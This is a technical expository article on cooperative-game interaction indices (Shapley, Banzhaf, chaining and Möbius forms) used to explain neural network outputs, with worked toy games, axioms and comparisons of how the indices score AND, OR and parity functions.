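# Banzhaf and Owen Interaction Indices for Explaining Neural Network Outputs

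## How a network's output becomes a cooperative game

An interaction index is a formula from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can achieve in groups. A game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a payoff to every group of them. The index measures how much a chosen set of players achieves jointly beyond what its members achieve apart. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the general version in 1999. In decision theory, the players are the criteria by which someone ranks options, and *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) describes the index as a central tool in that field for modelling how criteria interact. Researchers who try to explain neural networks treat the network's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff, so a high score identifies inputs that jointly affect the output.

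The usual interaction index extends the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a joint gain. Alternative indices build on the work of John Banzhaf, a lawyer who studied voting power, and Guillermo Owen, a mathematician who studied games whose players form blocs in advance. All of these indices are defined on cooperative games, so anyone applying them to a network must first construct a game from it.

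Scores for single inputs are often not enough. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain CLIP and similar models, which rate how well a caption fits a picture. In one example, the strongest interaction is between the word piece "doll" in the caption and an image patch that shows the printed word "dollar". Separate heat maps for the patches and the words could mark both as important without showing the link between them.

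### Masking and the value function

The players are the n parts of one particular input to the network, which may be columns of a table, patches of an image, or tokens, the word pieces into which a language model splits text. N is the set of all players, and a coalition T is any subset of N. The value v(T) is one number from the network's output, such as the score for one class, when the parts in T are left in place and the others are masked. The value function v assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ subsets, with v(N) as the output on the intact input and v(∅) as the output with everything masked.

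For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues record the similarity between the masked picture and the masked caption, multiplied by a learned constant of about 100. Image patches and caption tokens are players in the same game, so a coalition might contain forty patches and three tokens. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses the same game for BiomedCLIP, a medical model of this type.

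The word "mask" covers several decisions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they record, and how they summarize each input's influence. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 existing methods into this scheme and notes that each relies on a set function that can be viewed as a cooperative game. Interaction indices belong to the summarizing step, after the removal method and the model behaviour have been chosen.

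The simplest way to remove an input is to overwrite it with a fixed value, called the baseline. Baniecki and colleagues do this for image patches, which they set to zero after the usual image normalization. For text, they use the attention mask that language encoders already have, in which a 1 keeps a token and a 0 makes the attention layers skip it. They leave the markers for the beginning and end of the text unmasked. They also list alternatives, such as deleting the words or replacing them with the tokenizer's placeholder for an unknown or hidden word, and acknowledge that the choice may affect the value of the empty input. In their own check, that value stayed about constant across captions of different lengths.

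A third option is to fill in the missing inputs many times with values from a dataset and use the average output as v(T). *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines v as the model's prediction with the missing inputs either masked or averaged over in this way ("marginalized out"). One can draw the fill-in values without regard to the inputs still in place, or only from cases that agree with them, and the two averages differ when the inputs are correlated.

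The choice of baseline can change how inputs interact. Suppose a toy network computes x₁·x₂ and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). If the baseline is 0 for both inputs, the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so neither input has any effect without the other. If the baseline is instead 0 for the first input and 2 for the second, then v(∅) = 0·2 = 0, v({1}) = 1·2 = 2, v({2}) = 0·1 = 0 and v({1,2}) = 1·1 = 1. The first input alone adds 2 and the second alone adds nothing, but together they add 1, which is 1 less than the sum of their separate effects.

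The joint effect has therefore gone from +1 to −1 with the same network and input. For a general baseline (b₁, b₂) it equals (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), and averaging over a dataset with independent inputs gives the same expression with the inputs' means in place of b₁ and b₂. No choice of index can remove this dependence, because with only two players there are no others to average over, and the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both return exactly these values. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates a method's treatment of the input distribution from its choice of game-theoretic measure.

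Heavy masking is also a problem because a picture with most of its patches set to zero is unlike most of what the network was trained on, yet the network's output for it still goes into v. In one photograph from the CLIP experiments, Baniecki and colleagues masked the faces of a smiling man and child but left "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption. The similarity fell below its value for the fully masked pair. Textbook games often rule out such decreases by assuming that adding players to a coalition never lowers its value. In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to these measures for explainable AI, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for the games they mainly consider.

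By convention, a cooperative game has v(∅) = 0, which a real network rarely satisfies. Subtracting v(∅) from every value restores the convention without changing any of the differences below, because the constant cancels.

### Joint effects: the discrete derivative and the Möbius coefficient

The basic quantity for a single input i is its marginal contribution to a coalition T that lacks it:

$$\Delta_i v(T) = v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T).$$

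For a pair, one asks how much the contribution of i changes when j is there too. That is the discrete derivative:

$$\Delta_{\{i,j\}} v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

The expression is symmetric in i and j, so it doesn't matter which joins second. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) covers the case with no other inputs. If the output is α with neither input, β and γ with one input each, and δ with both, the pair's joint effect is δ − β − γ + α. Three small functions show what the sign of this effect means.

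| Function | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Joint effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the AND, the inputs have synergy because neither changes the output alone. In the OR, they are redundant because once one is present, adding the other changes nothing. In the sum, each input adds 1 whether or not the other is present, so they don't interact.

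The discrete derivative can be negative even when adding an input never lowers the output. This happens with OR, which Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, use as an example of a monotone game with a negative joint term. The derivative is also negative when two inputs interfere with each other and lower the output. To distinguish this interference from the duplication in OR, one has to check the four outputs.

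For larger sets the definition repeats itself. The joint effect of S is the joint effect of S without i when i is present, minus the same thing when i is absent. Unrolled, this gives an alternating sum over the subsets of S:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T\cup L).$$

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the interpretation of the sign from pairs to sets of any size. This interpretation needs some care for sets of three or more inputs. For example, an OR of three inputs is maximally redundant. The first two inputs have a joint effect of −1 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present, so the joint effect of all three is 0 − (−1) = +1. The sign is positive because the third input removes a redundancy between the other two, which few people would call synergy.

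Setting T = ∅ gives the Möbius coefficient, which economists know as the Harsanyi dividend:

$$m(S) = \Delta_S v(\emptyset) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

One can also compute the coefficients m(R) starting from the smallest sets. The coefficient of a single input i is v({i}) minus v(∅). The coefficient of a pair is v({i,j}) minus v(∅) and the coefficients of the two single inputs, and larger sets follow the same pattern. So v(T) is the sum of m(R) over all subsets R of T. This makes every value function a weighted sum of ANDs, where the AND for a set R equals 1 when all of R is present and 0 otherwise, and m(R) is its weight. For example, the OR of two inputs is "first" plus "second" minus "first AND second".

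Discrete derivatives are sums of these coefficients. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that the marginal contribution of i to T is the sum of m(R∪{i}) over all R ⊆ T. Likewise, for a set S, Δ_S v(T) is the sum of m(R∪S) over all R ⊆ T. Each coefficient therefore belongs to one fixed set of inputs, while a discrete derivative depends on which other inputs are present and changes exactly when they complete a larger AND.

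### The Shapley value and the Shapley interaction index

A single input has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for each coalition that it could join. The Shapley value is a particular average of them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\;\Delta_i v(T).$$

The fraction is the probability that T is the set of inputs ahead of i when all n inputs are ordered at random. The sets T of each size from 0 to n−1 have a total weight of 1/n, however many there are. The value divides each Möbius coefficient m(T) equally among the members of T, so φᵢ is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency.

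Grabisch and Roubens carried this over to sets by averaging discrete derivatives in the same spirit:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\;\Delta_S v(T).$$

This is the Shapley interaction index. Its weights come from merging the members of S into one player, which leaves n − |S| + 1 players, and putting these in random order. The fraction is the probability that T is the set of players ahead of the merged player. Again, each size of T gets the same total weight. Thies and colleagues treat the Shapley and Banzhaf versions as two cases of one formula, a weighted sum of Δ_S v(T) whose weights depend only on the sizes of the sets.

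The random line also yields the Möbius form of the index. The coefficient m(R) of a set R that contains S enters Δ_S v(T) only if T includes every member of R outside S. There are |R| − |S| of those, and they all stand ahead of the fused player when that player comes last among the |R| − |S| + 1 of them. This happens with probability 1/(|R| − |S| + 1), and so

$$I(S) = \sum_{R\supseteq S} \frac{m(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

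*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) defines the index through the Möbius coefficients, which is a much better form for hand calculation. For a single input, the index reduces to the Shapley value.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, interpret the pairwise index as the change in the Shapley value of i when j goes from always absent to always present. The index does not divide up the output because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, the scores of the single inputs already sum to v(N) − v(∅), and the additional scores of pairs and larger sets do not generally sum to zero.

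### The worked game

A five-input example will serve for comparing the indices by hand:

$$v(T) = [2\in T] \;-\; [1,3\in T] \;+\; 3\cdot[1,3,4,5\in T],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. No real network computes this, but it is not hard to picture one that behaves like it. Zhang and colleagues use the two eyes of a face as their example of a pair whose interaction depends on the rest of the face. Let inputs 1 and 3 be the eyes, 4 and 5 the nose and mouth, 2 a patch of hair, and the output a score for "human face". Hair adds 1 by itself. Two dark spots on an otherwise blank image look more like buttons, and they cost a point. With nose and mouth in place, the same two spots complete a face.

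The formula is already a sum of ANDs, so the Möbius coefficients can be read off it directly: m({2}) = 1, m({1,3}) = −1, m({1,3,4,5}) = 3, and all others are zero. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the inputs in its set. Inputs 1 and 3 therefore each get −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, input 2 gets 1, and inputs 4 and 5 each get 3/4. These values sum to v(N) = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

Among the pairs, {4,5} scores 3/(4 − 2 + 1) = 1. The pairs {1,4}, {1,5}, {3,4} and {3,5} get the same score, because the only coefficient that contains them is the 3. Any pair with input 2 in it scores 0. The five positive pairs add up to 5, in a game whose total is 3, which is the missing efficiency in numbers. That leaves the eyes:

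$$I(\{1,3\}) = \frac{-1}{1} + \frac{3}{3} = 0.$$

The Shapley interaction index for inputs 1 and 3 is therefore zero, indicating no interaction. Here is their discrete derivative in each of the eight possible contexts.

| Other inputs in place | Joint effect of 1 and 3 | Average for this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1 | −1 |
| {2}, {4}, {5} | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| {2,4}, {2,5}, {4,5} | −1, −1, +2 | 0 |
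| {2,4,5} | +2 | +2 |

The joint effect is −1 in six contexts and +2 in the two that contain both 4 and 5, so the zero comes only from averaging the right-hand column. The pair {1,2} gets the same score, but its joint effect is 0 in all eight contexts because no AND in the game contains both 1 and 2.

Kępczyński and Skibski object to zeros like the one for {1,2}. In a game where A and B together produce one unit of a good and C and D together produce another, the interaction index for {A,C} is zero, which they consider an unfair measure of the pair's joint importance. They seem to want the index to measure something other than interaction. A and C may both be important, but neither changes the other's value, so zero is correct. The zero for {1,3} is more troubling because it concerns interaction itself.

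The Shapley score of 0 can be defended, because the index is an average and 0 is the correct average under its weights. In the reading of Zhang and colleagues, input 1 has a Shapley value of 0 when input 3 is always absent, since neither AND that involves input 1 can then be satisfied. When input 3 is always present, the value is −1 + 3/3 = 0. Any index that adds up Möbius coefficients with fixed positive weights will also cancel exactly for some size of the last term. Changing the 3 in the worked game to a 4 would raise the Shapley score to 1/3 but might reduce another index to 0.

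However, "no interaction" is the wrong description of what the network does with the pair, because the average obscures how the interaction depends on the rest of the picture. The interaction between the eyes is +2 in the intact picture (bottom row) and −1 when they appear by themselves (top row).

One remedy, from Zhang and colleagues, is to keep the right-hand column. They show that the pairwise index is the plain mean of n − 1 components, one for each size of context, and they study the components separately. For the eyes these are −1, −1, 0 and +2, which shows the change of sign. This requires four numbers per pair instead of one, and a model with hundreds of inputs would require hundreds per pair. Positive and negative values still cancel within a component, as they do in the 0 for contexts of size two.

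The other option is to keep a single number and ask whether its weights suit the purpose. Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Intersection Shapley value, which divides each coefficient by |T| where the Shapley interaction index divides by |T| − |S| + 1. It gives {1,3} a score of −1/2 + 3/4 = +1/4, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and the bare Möbius coefficient is −1. The sign depends on how much weight the large AND gets relative to the small one. Shapley weights give each context size an equal share, so the single context {2,4,5} counts as much as the three contexts of size one combined. The Banzhaf interaction index instead weights all eight contexts equally.

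## The Banzhaf interaction index

Equal weights come from the study of voting. Lionel Penrose proposed them in 1946 to measure a voter's power, but hardly anyone noticed, and John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. Banzhaf wanted to show that the county board of Nassau, New York, had an unfair voting system. In his model of the board, six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 16 of the 30 votes to pass. Any two of the three large members can pass a measure, while one large member and all three small ones have at most 14 votes. The small members therefore never affect the outcome, even though they hold a sixth of the votes.

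Banzhaf's method was to count swings. A member has a swing when the others in favour would lose without that member and win with it. The other five members can form 32 coalitions, and a large member has a swing in the 16 that contain exactly one of the other two large members. Each large member therefore scores 16/32 = 1/2 and each small member scores 0. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games*, trace the equal weights to this counting, in which a swing is a swing whatever the size of the coalition. The same average works for any payoff, and game theorists call it the Banzhaf value:

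$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \Delta_i v(T).$$

In the worked game, input 4 adds 3 when inputs 1, 3 and 5 are all present, which is the case in 2 of its 16 contexts. Its value is therefore 6/16 = 3/8, and input 5 has the same value. Input 2 always adds 1, so its value is 1. Each eye (inputs 1 and 3) adds −1 in six contexts, +2 in two and nothing in the other eight, for a value of −2/16 = −1/8.

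Each eye has a Shapley value of +1/4 but a Banzhaf value of −1/8, so the two values differ on whether an eye raises or lowers the score. The five Banzhaf values, (−1/8, 1, −1/8, 3/8, 3/8), sum to 1.5 rather than v(N) = 3. Ridaoui and colleagues consider this shortfall harmless in voting, where there is no payoff to divide.

### From single inputs to sets

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, credit the extension to sets to Marc Roubens, who presented it at a meeting on multicriteria decisions in Brussels in October 1996. He replaced the marginal contribution by the discrete derivative and kept the equal weights:

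$$I_B(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|S|}} \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \Delta_S v(T).$$

The Banzhaf interaction index is the unweighted mean of the joint effects of S over the 2^(n−|S|) coalitions of inputs outside S. For a single input, it equals the Banzhaf value. For the eyes in the worked game, six joint effects are −1 and two are +2, so the index is −2/8 = −1/4, while the Shapley interaction index is 0.

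Grabisch and colleagues describe both indices as the expected joint effect of S when it joins a random coalition of the other inputs. For the Banzhaf interaction index, every coalition is equally likely, as if a fair coin toss decided whether to include each other input. For the Shapley interaction index, one first draws a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 other inputs, about 96% of Banzhaf draws contain between 40 and 60 of them, compared with 21% of Shapley draws. For a large model, the Banzhaf index therefore measures the joint effect of S almost entirely when about half of the other inputs are masked.

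Critics of the voting index object that real voters don't decide by tossing coins. This objection is much weaker for a network, because the analyst does the masking and can toss a coin for each input if that seems useful. The probability of keeping an input is then a design choice, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* defines a family of indices, one for each such probability.

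Positive and negative joint effects can still cancel when all contexts have equal weight. In Nassau County, two of the three large members need each other to pass a measure when the third is against it, so their joint effect is +1. When the third is in favour, either of the two is enough, and their joint effect is −1. Each case makes up half of the contexts, so the pair's Banzhaf interaction index is 0, as is its Shapley interaction index. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, warn against taking such a zero to mean that the players don't interact.

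### The axioms

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) gives a list of conditions that only the Banzhaf interaction index satisfies, and a nearly identical list that only the Shapley interaction index satisfies. Let Iᵛ(S) be the score of S in the game v, with v(∅) = 0.

Linearity means that scores add and scale along with the games:

$$I^{v+w}(S) = I^v(S) + I^w(S), \qquad I^{cv}(S) = c\,I^v(S).$$

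Averaging the outputs of two networks also averages their interaction scores. This does not hold for a probability computed from the averaged class scores, because that computation is not linear. Linearity alone implies only that Iᵛ(S) is some weighted sum of the 2ⁿ values of v.

The dummy axiom concerns an input i that adds the same amount to every coalition, so that v(T∪{i}) = v(T) + v({i}) whenever T lacks i. Such an input gets exactly that amount and interacts with nothing:

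$$I^v(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}), \qquad I^v(S\cup\{i\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every nonempty } S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}.$$

Input 2 of the worked game is a dummy. It scores 1, and every pair that contains it scores 0.

This axiom implies that the formula is built from discrete derivatives. In the AND of all inputs except i, only the coalitions N and N without i have the value 1. Since i is a dummy in this game, the score of {i,j} must be 0, so the weights on those two coalitions must be equal and opposite. Grabisch and Roubens repeat this step with smaller and smaller ANDs and find that adding i to a coalition always flips the sign of its weight. The same holds for j. The values v(T∪{i,j}), v(T∪{i}), v(T∪{j}) and v(T) therefore enter with signs +, −, −, + and a common weight. Their signed sum is the discrete derivative, which is the joint effect of the pair in the context T.

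Symmetry means that the labels of the inputs play no role. If π renames the inputs and πv is the renamed game, then

$$I^{\pi v}(\pi(S)) = I^v(S).$$

Under symmetry, the weight of a context T can depend only on the sizes of T, S and N. The linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms together allow the Shapley index, the Banzhaf index, the Möbius coefficient and many other indices. They also allow negative weights when S contains two or more inputs.

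The recursive axiom removes most of this freedom by tying the score of a set to the scores of smaller sets. For any member j of S, let v⁻ʲ be the game in which j is always absent. Let v⁺ʲ be the game in which j is always present, with v⁺ʲ(T) = v(T∪{j}) − v({j}). Then

$$I^v(S) = I^{v^{+j}}(S\setminus\{j\}) - I^{v^{-j}}(S\setminus\{j\}).$$

The interaction in S is the interaction among the other members with j present, minus their interaction with j absent. Zhang and colleagues interpret the Shapley interaction index of a pair this way. The interpretation also works for the Banzhaf index on the eyes. Without input 3, input 1 has no effect, so its Banzhaf value is 0. With input 3 always present, the game becomes [2∈T] − [1∈T] + 3·[1,4,5∈T], and the value of input 1 is −1 + 3/4 = −1/4. The difference is −1/4, as before.

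Grabisch and Roubens arrived at this axiom by considering what happens when two players merge. If i and j merge into one player, that player's value should be the value of i without j, plus the value of j without i, plus the interaction between them. They extend the idea to larger sets as an alternative recursive axiom and prove that, given linearity, dummy and symmetry, the two versions are equivalent.

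Under either version, the weights for single inputs determine the weights for sets. A context of S gets the weight it would have for a single player in the game where S is fused into one player, which has n − |S| + 1 players. The Banzhaf value gives every context the weight 1/2^(m − 1) in a game of m players, so each context of S gets the weight 1/2^(n − |S|). The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices therefore differ only because they score single inputs differently.

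### 2-efficiency

The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. To get the Banzhaf value, one replaces efficiency by a condition on mergers. Let v₍ᵢⱼ₎ be the game in which i and j are a single player [ij], who brings both of them along. 2-efficiency means that the merged player gets exactly what the two had before:

$$\beta_i^{\,v} + \beta_j^{\,v} = \beta_{[ij]}^{\,v_{(ij)}}.$$

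Equal weights follow in a few lines. Let pₜ(n) be the weight of a context with t members in a game of n players. Adding up the values of i and j, with T running over the coalitions that contain neither, gives

$$\sum_{T} \Big( 2p_{t+1}(n)\, v(T\cup\{i,j\}) + \big(p_t(n)-p_{t+1}(n)\big)\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) + v(T\cup\{j\})\big] - 2p_t(n)\, v(T) \Big).$$

In the merged game no coalition contains only one of the two players, so the terms with v(T∪{i}) and v(T∪{j}) must cancel. This requires pₜ(n) = pₜ₊₁(n), so the weight is the same for all coalition sizes. The remaining terms match only if 2pₜ(n) = pₜ(n−1), so each added player halves the weight. A one-player game has a single context with weight 1, so the weight for n players is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

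Merging the nose and mouth in the worked game illustrates the property. Their Banzhaf values are 3/8 each, which sum to 3/4. After the merger, the large AND has three members, and the merged input's Banzhaf value is also 3/4. Their Shapley values are 3/4 each, which sum to 1.5, but the merged input's Shapley value is only 1. The property is attractive for explaining images, where the user has to decide how finely to divide the image, because splitting one patch into two leaves their total Banzhaf value unchanged.

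The guarantee covers only the two inputs that merge, and merging them can change the scores of the others. When nose and mouth become one patch, the Banzhaf value of each eye goes from −1/8 to −1/2 + 3/4 = +1/4, and the interaction between the eyes goes from −1/4 to −1 + 3/2 = +1/2. The coarser grid changes the sign of both. The Shapley score of the eyes also changes, from 0 to 1/2. The guarantee also doesn't extend to merging three inputs at once. In an AND of three inputs, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but a single player that merges all three has a value of 1.

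There is also a version of 2-efficiency for sets. If S is any set of other inputs, the interaction score of S together with the merged player [ij] must equal the score of S together with i plus the score of S together with j.

In the worked game, an eye scores 3/4 with the nose, 3/4 with the mouth, and 3/2 with the two merged. Grabisch and Roubens prove that this condition can replace both ordinary 2-efficiency and the recursive axiom. To fix the scale, they must also assume that a set with no other inputs around it scores its own joint effect.

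### Is the recursive axiom just the answer in disguise?

Fujimoto and colleagues think it comes close. They call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a set of inputs that have no effect on any coalition until all of them are present. In the worked game, the eyes form one partnership, and the nose and mouth form another. Since a partnership acts like one player, the condition requires the interaction among its members to equal the value of the player formed by merging them. Merging the eyes gives a player with the Banzhaf value −1 + 3/4 = −1/4, which matches the pair's score.

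This condition is easier to defend than the recursion, but Fujimoto and colleagues show that the two are equivalent for any index that is linear and symmetric and treats a partnership with a constant effect as it would a dummy. Their objection is therefore only to how the index is justified. They also add monotonicity conditions, which ensure that the weights are never negative.

They offer another route that I find more telling than either—

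 a rule of proportion. It requires the interaction within a partnership to be a fixed multiple of the value of any one member, where the multiple depends only on the size of the partnership. Combined with 2-efficiency, this rule leads to the Banzhaf interaction index once more. Combined with efficiency, it leads away from the Shapley interaction index to the chaining interaction index, which Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, introduced as another extension of the Shapley value. It multiplies each Möbius coefficient m(T) by |S|/|T|, which gives the eyes −1 + 3/2 = +1/2. The Shapley value thus has at least two reasonable extensions to sets, and they disagree about the eyes, while both routes from the Banzhaf value end at −1/4.

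### Equivalent formulas

The Möbius form follows as it did for the Shapley interaction index, except that each of the |T| − |S| members of T outside S is now present with probability 1/2, independently of the others:

$$I_B(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

For the eyes, this is −1 + 3/4 = −1/4. The other pairs among inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5 appear only in the large AND, so each scores 3/4.

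Another form uses calculus. Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension, from 1972, turns the game into a smooth function by letting each input be present with a probability xᵢ between 0 and 1:

$$g(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{T\subseteq N} v(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i\prod_{i\notin T}(1-x_i) = \sum_{T\subseteq N} m(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i.$$

This is the expected output when the inputs come and go independently. Differentiating it once with respect to each member of S removes every term that doesn't contain S and strips the members of S from the rest. At the point where all probabilities are 1/2, each remaining term is m(T)/2^(|T|−|S|). The Banzhaf interaction index is therefore the derivative of g at the centre of the cube:

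$$I_B(S) = \frac{\partial^{|S|} g}{\prod_{i\in S}\partial x_i}\Big(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12\Big).$$

Grabisch and colleagues show that averaging the derivative over the whole cube also gives the Banzhaf interaction index. The Shapley interaction index is the average of the derivative along the diagonal, where all inputs have the same probability λ, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In the worked game, g = x₂ − x₁x₃ + 3x₁x₃x₄x₅, and the mixed partial derivative with respect to the eyes, x₁ and x₃, is −1 + 3x₄x₅. On the diagonal, where every xᵢ = λ, this becomes −1 + 3λ². Several indices summarize this curve in different ways.

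| Index | What it takes from the curve −1 + 3λ² | Score of {1,3} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius coefficient | value at λ = 0 | −1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | value at λ = 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Shapley interaction | plain average from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Chaining interaction | average with weight 2λ | +1/2 |
| Joint effect in the intact input | value at λ = 1 | +2 |

The curve crosses zero at λ ≈ 0.58. The interaction between the eyes is negative below this value, when fewer inputs tend to be present, and positive above it, so the negative Banzhaf score depends heavily on the choice of λ = 1/2.

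The last form comes from computer science, where the Fourier transform breaks a function on sets into parity functions. The parity function of S is χ_S(T) = (−1)^|S∩T|, which equals +1 if T contains an even number of members of S and −1 otherwise. Every v is a weighted sum of these functions, and the weight of χ_S is the Fourier coefficient

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(T).$$

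To connect this with the index, one writes out all the discrete derivatives in the definition. Each of the 2ⁿ coalitions then appears exactly once, with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number of members of S:

$$I_B(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\setminus T|}\,v(T) = (-2)^{|S|}\,\hat v(S).$$

The second equality holds because |S∖T| = |S| − |S∩T|, which accounts for the sign, and the different fractions in front account for the power of 2. For a pair, the middle expression is twice the difference between the mean output with both inputs or neither present and the mean output with exactly one present.

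*Bases and transforms of set functions* (Grabisch, 2015) lists the properties that follow from this connection. Distinct parity functions are uncorrelated over uniformly random coalitions, so the squared Fourier coefficients of the nonempty sets add up to the variance of v. In the worked game, the variance is about 0.68. Input 2 has a score of 1 and contributes (1/2)² = 0.25, or 37% of the variance. The set {1,3,4,5} has a score of 3 but contributes only (3/16)² ≈ 0.035, or 5%. Raw Banzhaf scores for sets of different sizes are thus on different scales, so each score should be divided by 2^|S| before single inputs, pairs and larger sets are ranked together.

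The same division also recovers v(N), the output for the intact input. If I_B(∅) is defined as the mean output, v(N) equals the sum of I_B(S)/2^|S| over all sets S. In the worked game, the sets of size 0 to 4 contribute 7/16, 3/4, 7/8, 3/4 and 3/16, which sum to 3. The mean and the interactions account for the part of the output that the single values leave out.

### An AND of ten inputs

The Möbius forms of the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices for a set S differ only in how they weight the coefficient of each AND that contains S. If the AND has k members outside S, the Banzhaf index multiplies its coefficient by 1/2ᵏ and the Shapley index by 1/(k+1).

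| Members outside S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf factor | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/256 |
| Shapley factor | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The factors agree for k = 0 and k = 1, so the two indices can give a pair of inputs different scores only if both inputs belong to some AND of at least four inputs. The indices therefore agree on every pair in a model whose effects involve at most three inputs. For larger k, the factors separate quickly because the Banzhaf factor falls exponentially, as Marichal and Roubens point out.

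Let v be 1 when all ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of the full set, so each pair scores 1/2⁸ = 1/256 under Banzhaf and 1/9 under Shapley. Two inputs have a joint effect only when the other eight are all present, which is one context in 256. The Shapley index gives that context a ninth of the total weight because it divides the weight equally among the nine possible context sizes, and no other context has size eight.

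The Banzhaf index is also close to zero for pairs of inputs when many inputs are redundant. In an OR of ten inputs, a pair has a joint effect of −1 only when the other eight are absent, so it scores −1/256 under Banzhaf and −1/9 under Shapley. The same would happen with an object that appears in ten patches of a picture if the network could recognize it from any one of them.

The full set of Banzhaf scores still captures the interaction, since the set of all ten inputs scores 1, but few people compute scores for sets that large. The AND's 1,024 Fourier coefficients all have equal magnitude, so the 45 pairs account for only 4.4% of the variance. Estimating the pair scores from random masks is also unreliable. More than a third of the time, 1,000 masks drawn uniformly at random will not include the full coalition, and every estimate will be 0.

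The Banzhaf score of 1/256 accurately describes the network's behaviour on half-masked inputs, where the output is almost always 0 regardless of the pair. But it explains the intact input poorly, because masking any single input switches the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley score of 1/9 is large enough to show some of this effect.

### A parity of four inputs

The parity game gives the opposite result. Let v be 1 when an odd number of the four inputs is present and 0 otherwise. Masking any input always changes the output, but whether the output rises or falls depends on all the other inputs.

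For a pair, the joint effect is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when an even number of the other two inputs is present and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2 when exactly one is. There are two contexts of each kind:

$$I_B = \frac{-2+2+2-2}{4} = 0, \qquad I = \frac{-2+2-2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}.$$

The Shapley index groups the two middle contexts into one size class, so two classes are negative and one is positive. The Möbius coefficients give the same result. They are 1 for single inputs, −2 for pairs, 4 for triples and −8 for the full set. Since each pair lies in two triples, the Banzhaf score is −2 + 2·(4/2) − 8/4 = 0, and the Shapley score is −2 + 2·(4/2) − 8/3 = −2/3.

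The Fourier form shows why the Banzhaf score must be zero. The game equals 1/2 minus half the parity function of all four inputs, so its only nonzero coefficients belong to the empty set and the full set. Each individual input, pair and triple therefore scores 0, and the full set scores (−2)⁴·(−1/2) = −8. For any number of inputs, a pure parity function contributes nothing to the Banzhaf scores of smaller sets.

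The −2/3 is hard to interpret. For the parity of five inputs, the size classes for a pair are −2, +2, −2 and +2, and the Shapley score is 0. With six inputs, the score is −2/5. The score depends on whether the number of inputs is even, which has nothing to do with how any two of them work together.

Someone who computes only single and pair Banzhaf scores for the parity of four inputs would get ten zeros, and might conclude that the network ignores its inputs when it responds to every one. The Shapley scores would be four zeros and six values of −2/3, which look like mild redundancy between inputs that are not redundant. Under both indices, the parity shows up properly only in the score of −8 for all four inputs together.

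## Banzhaf interactions as a best fit, and the choice of how many inputs stay

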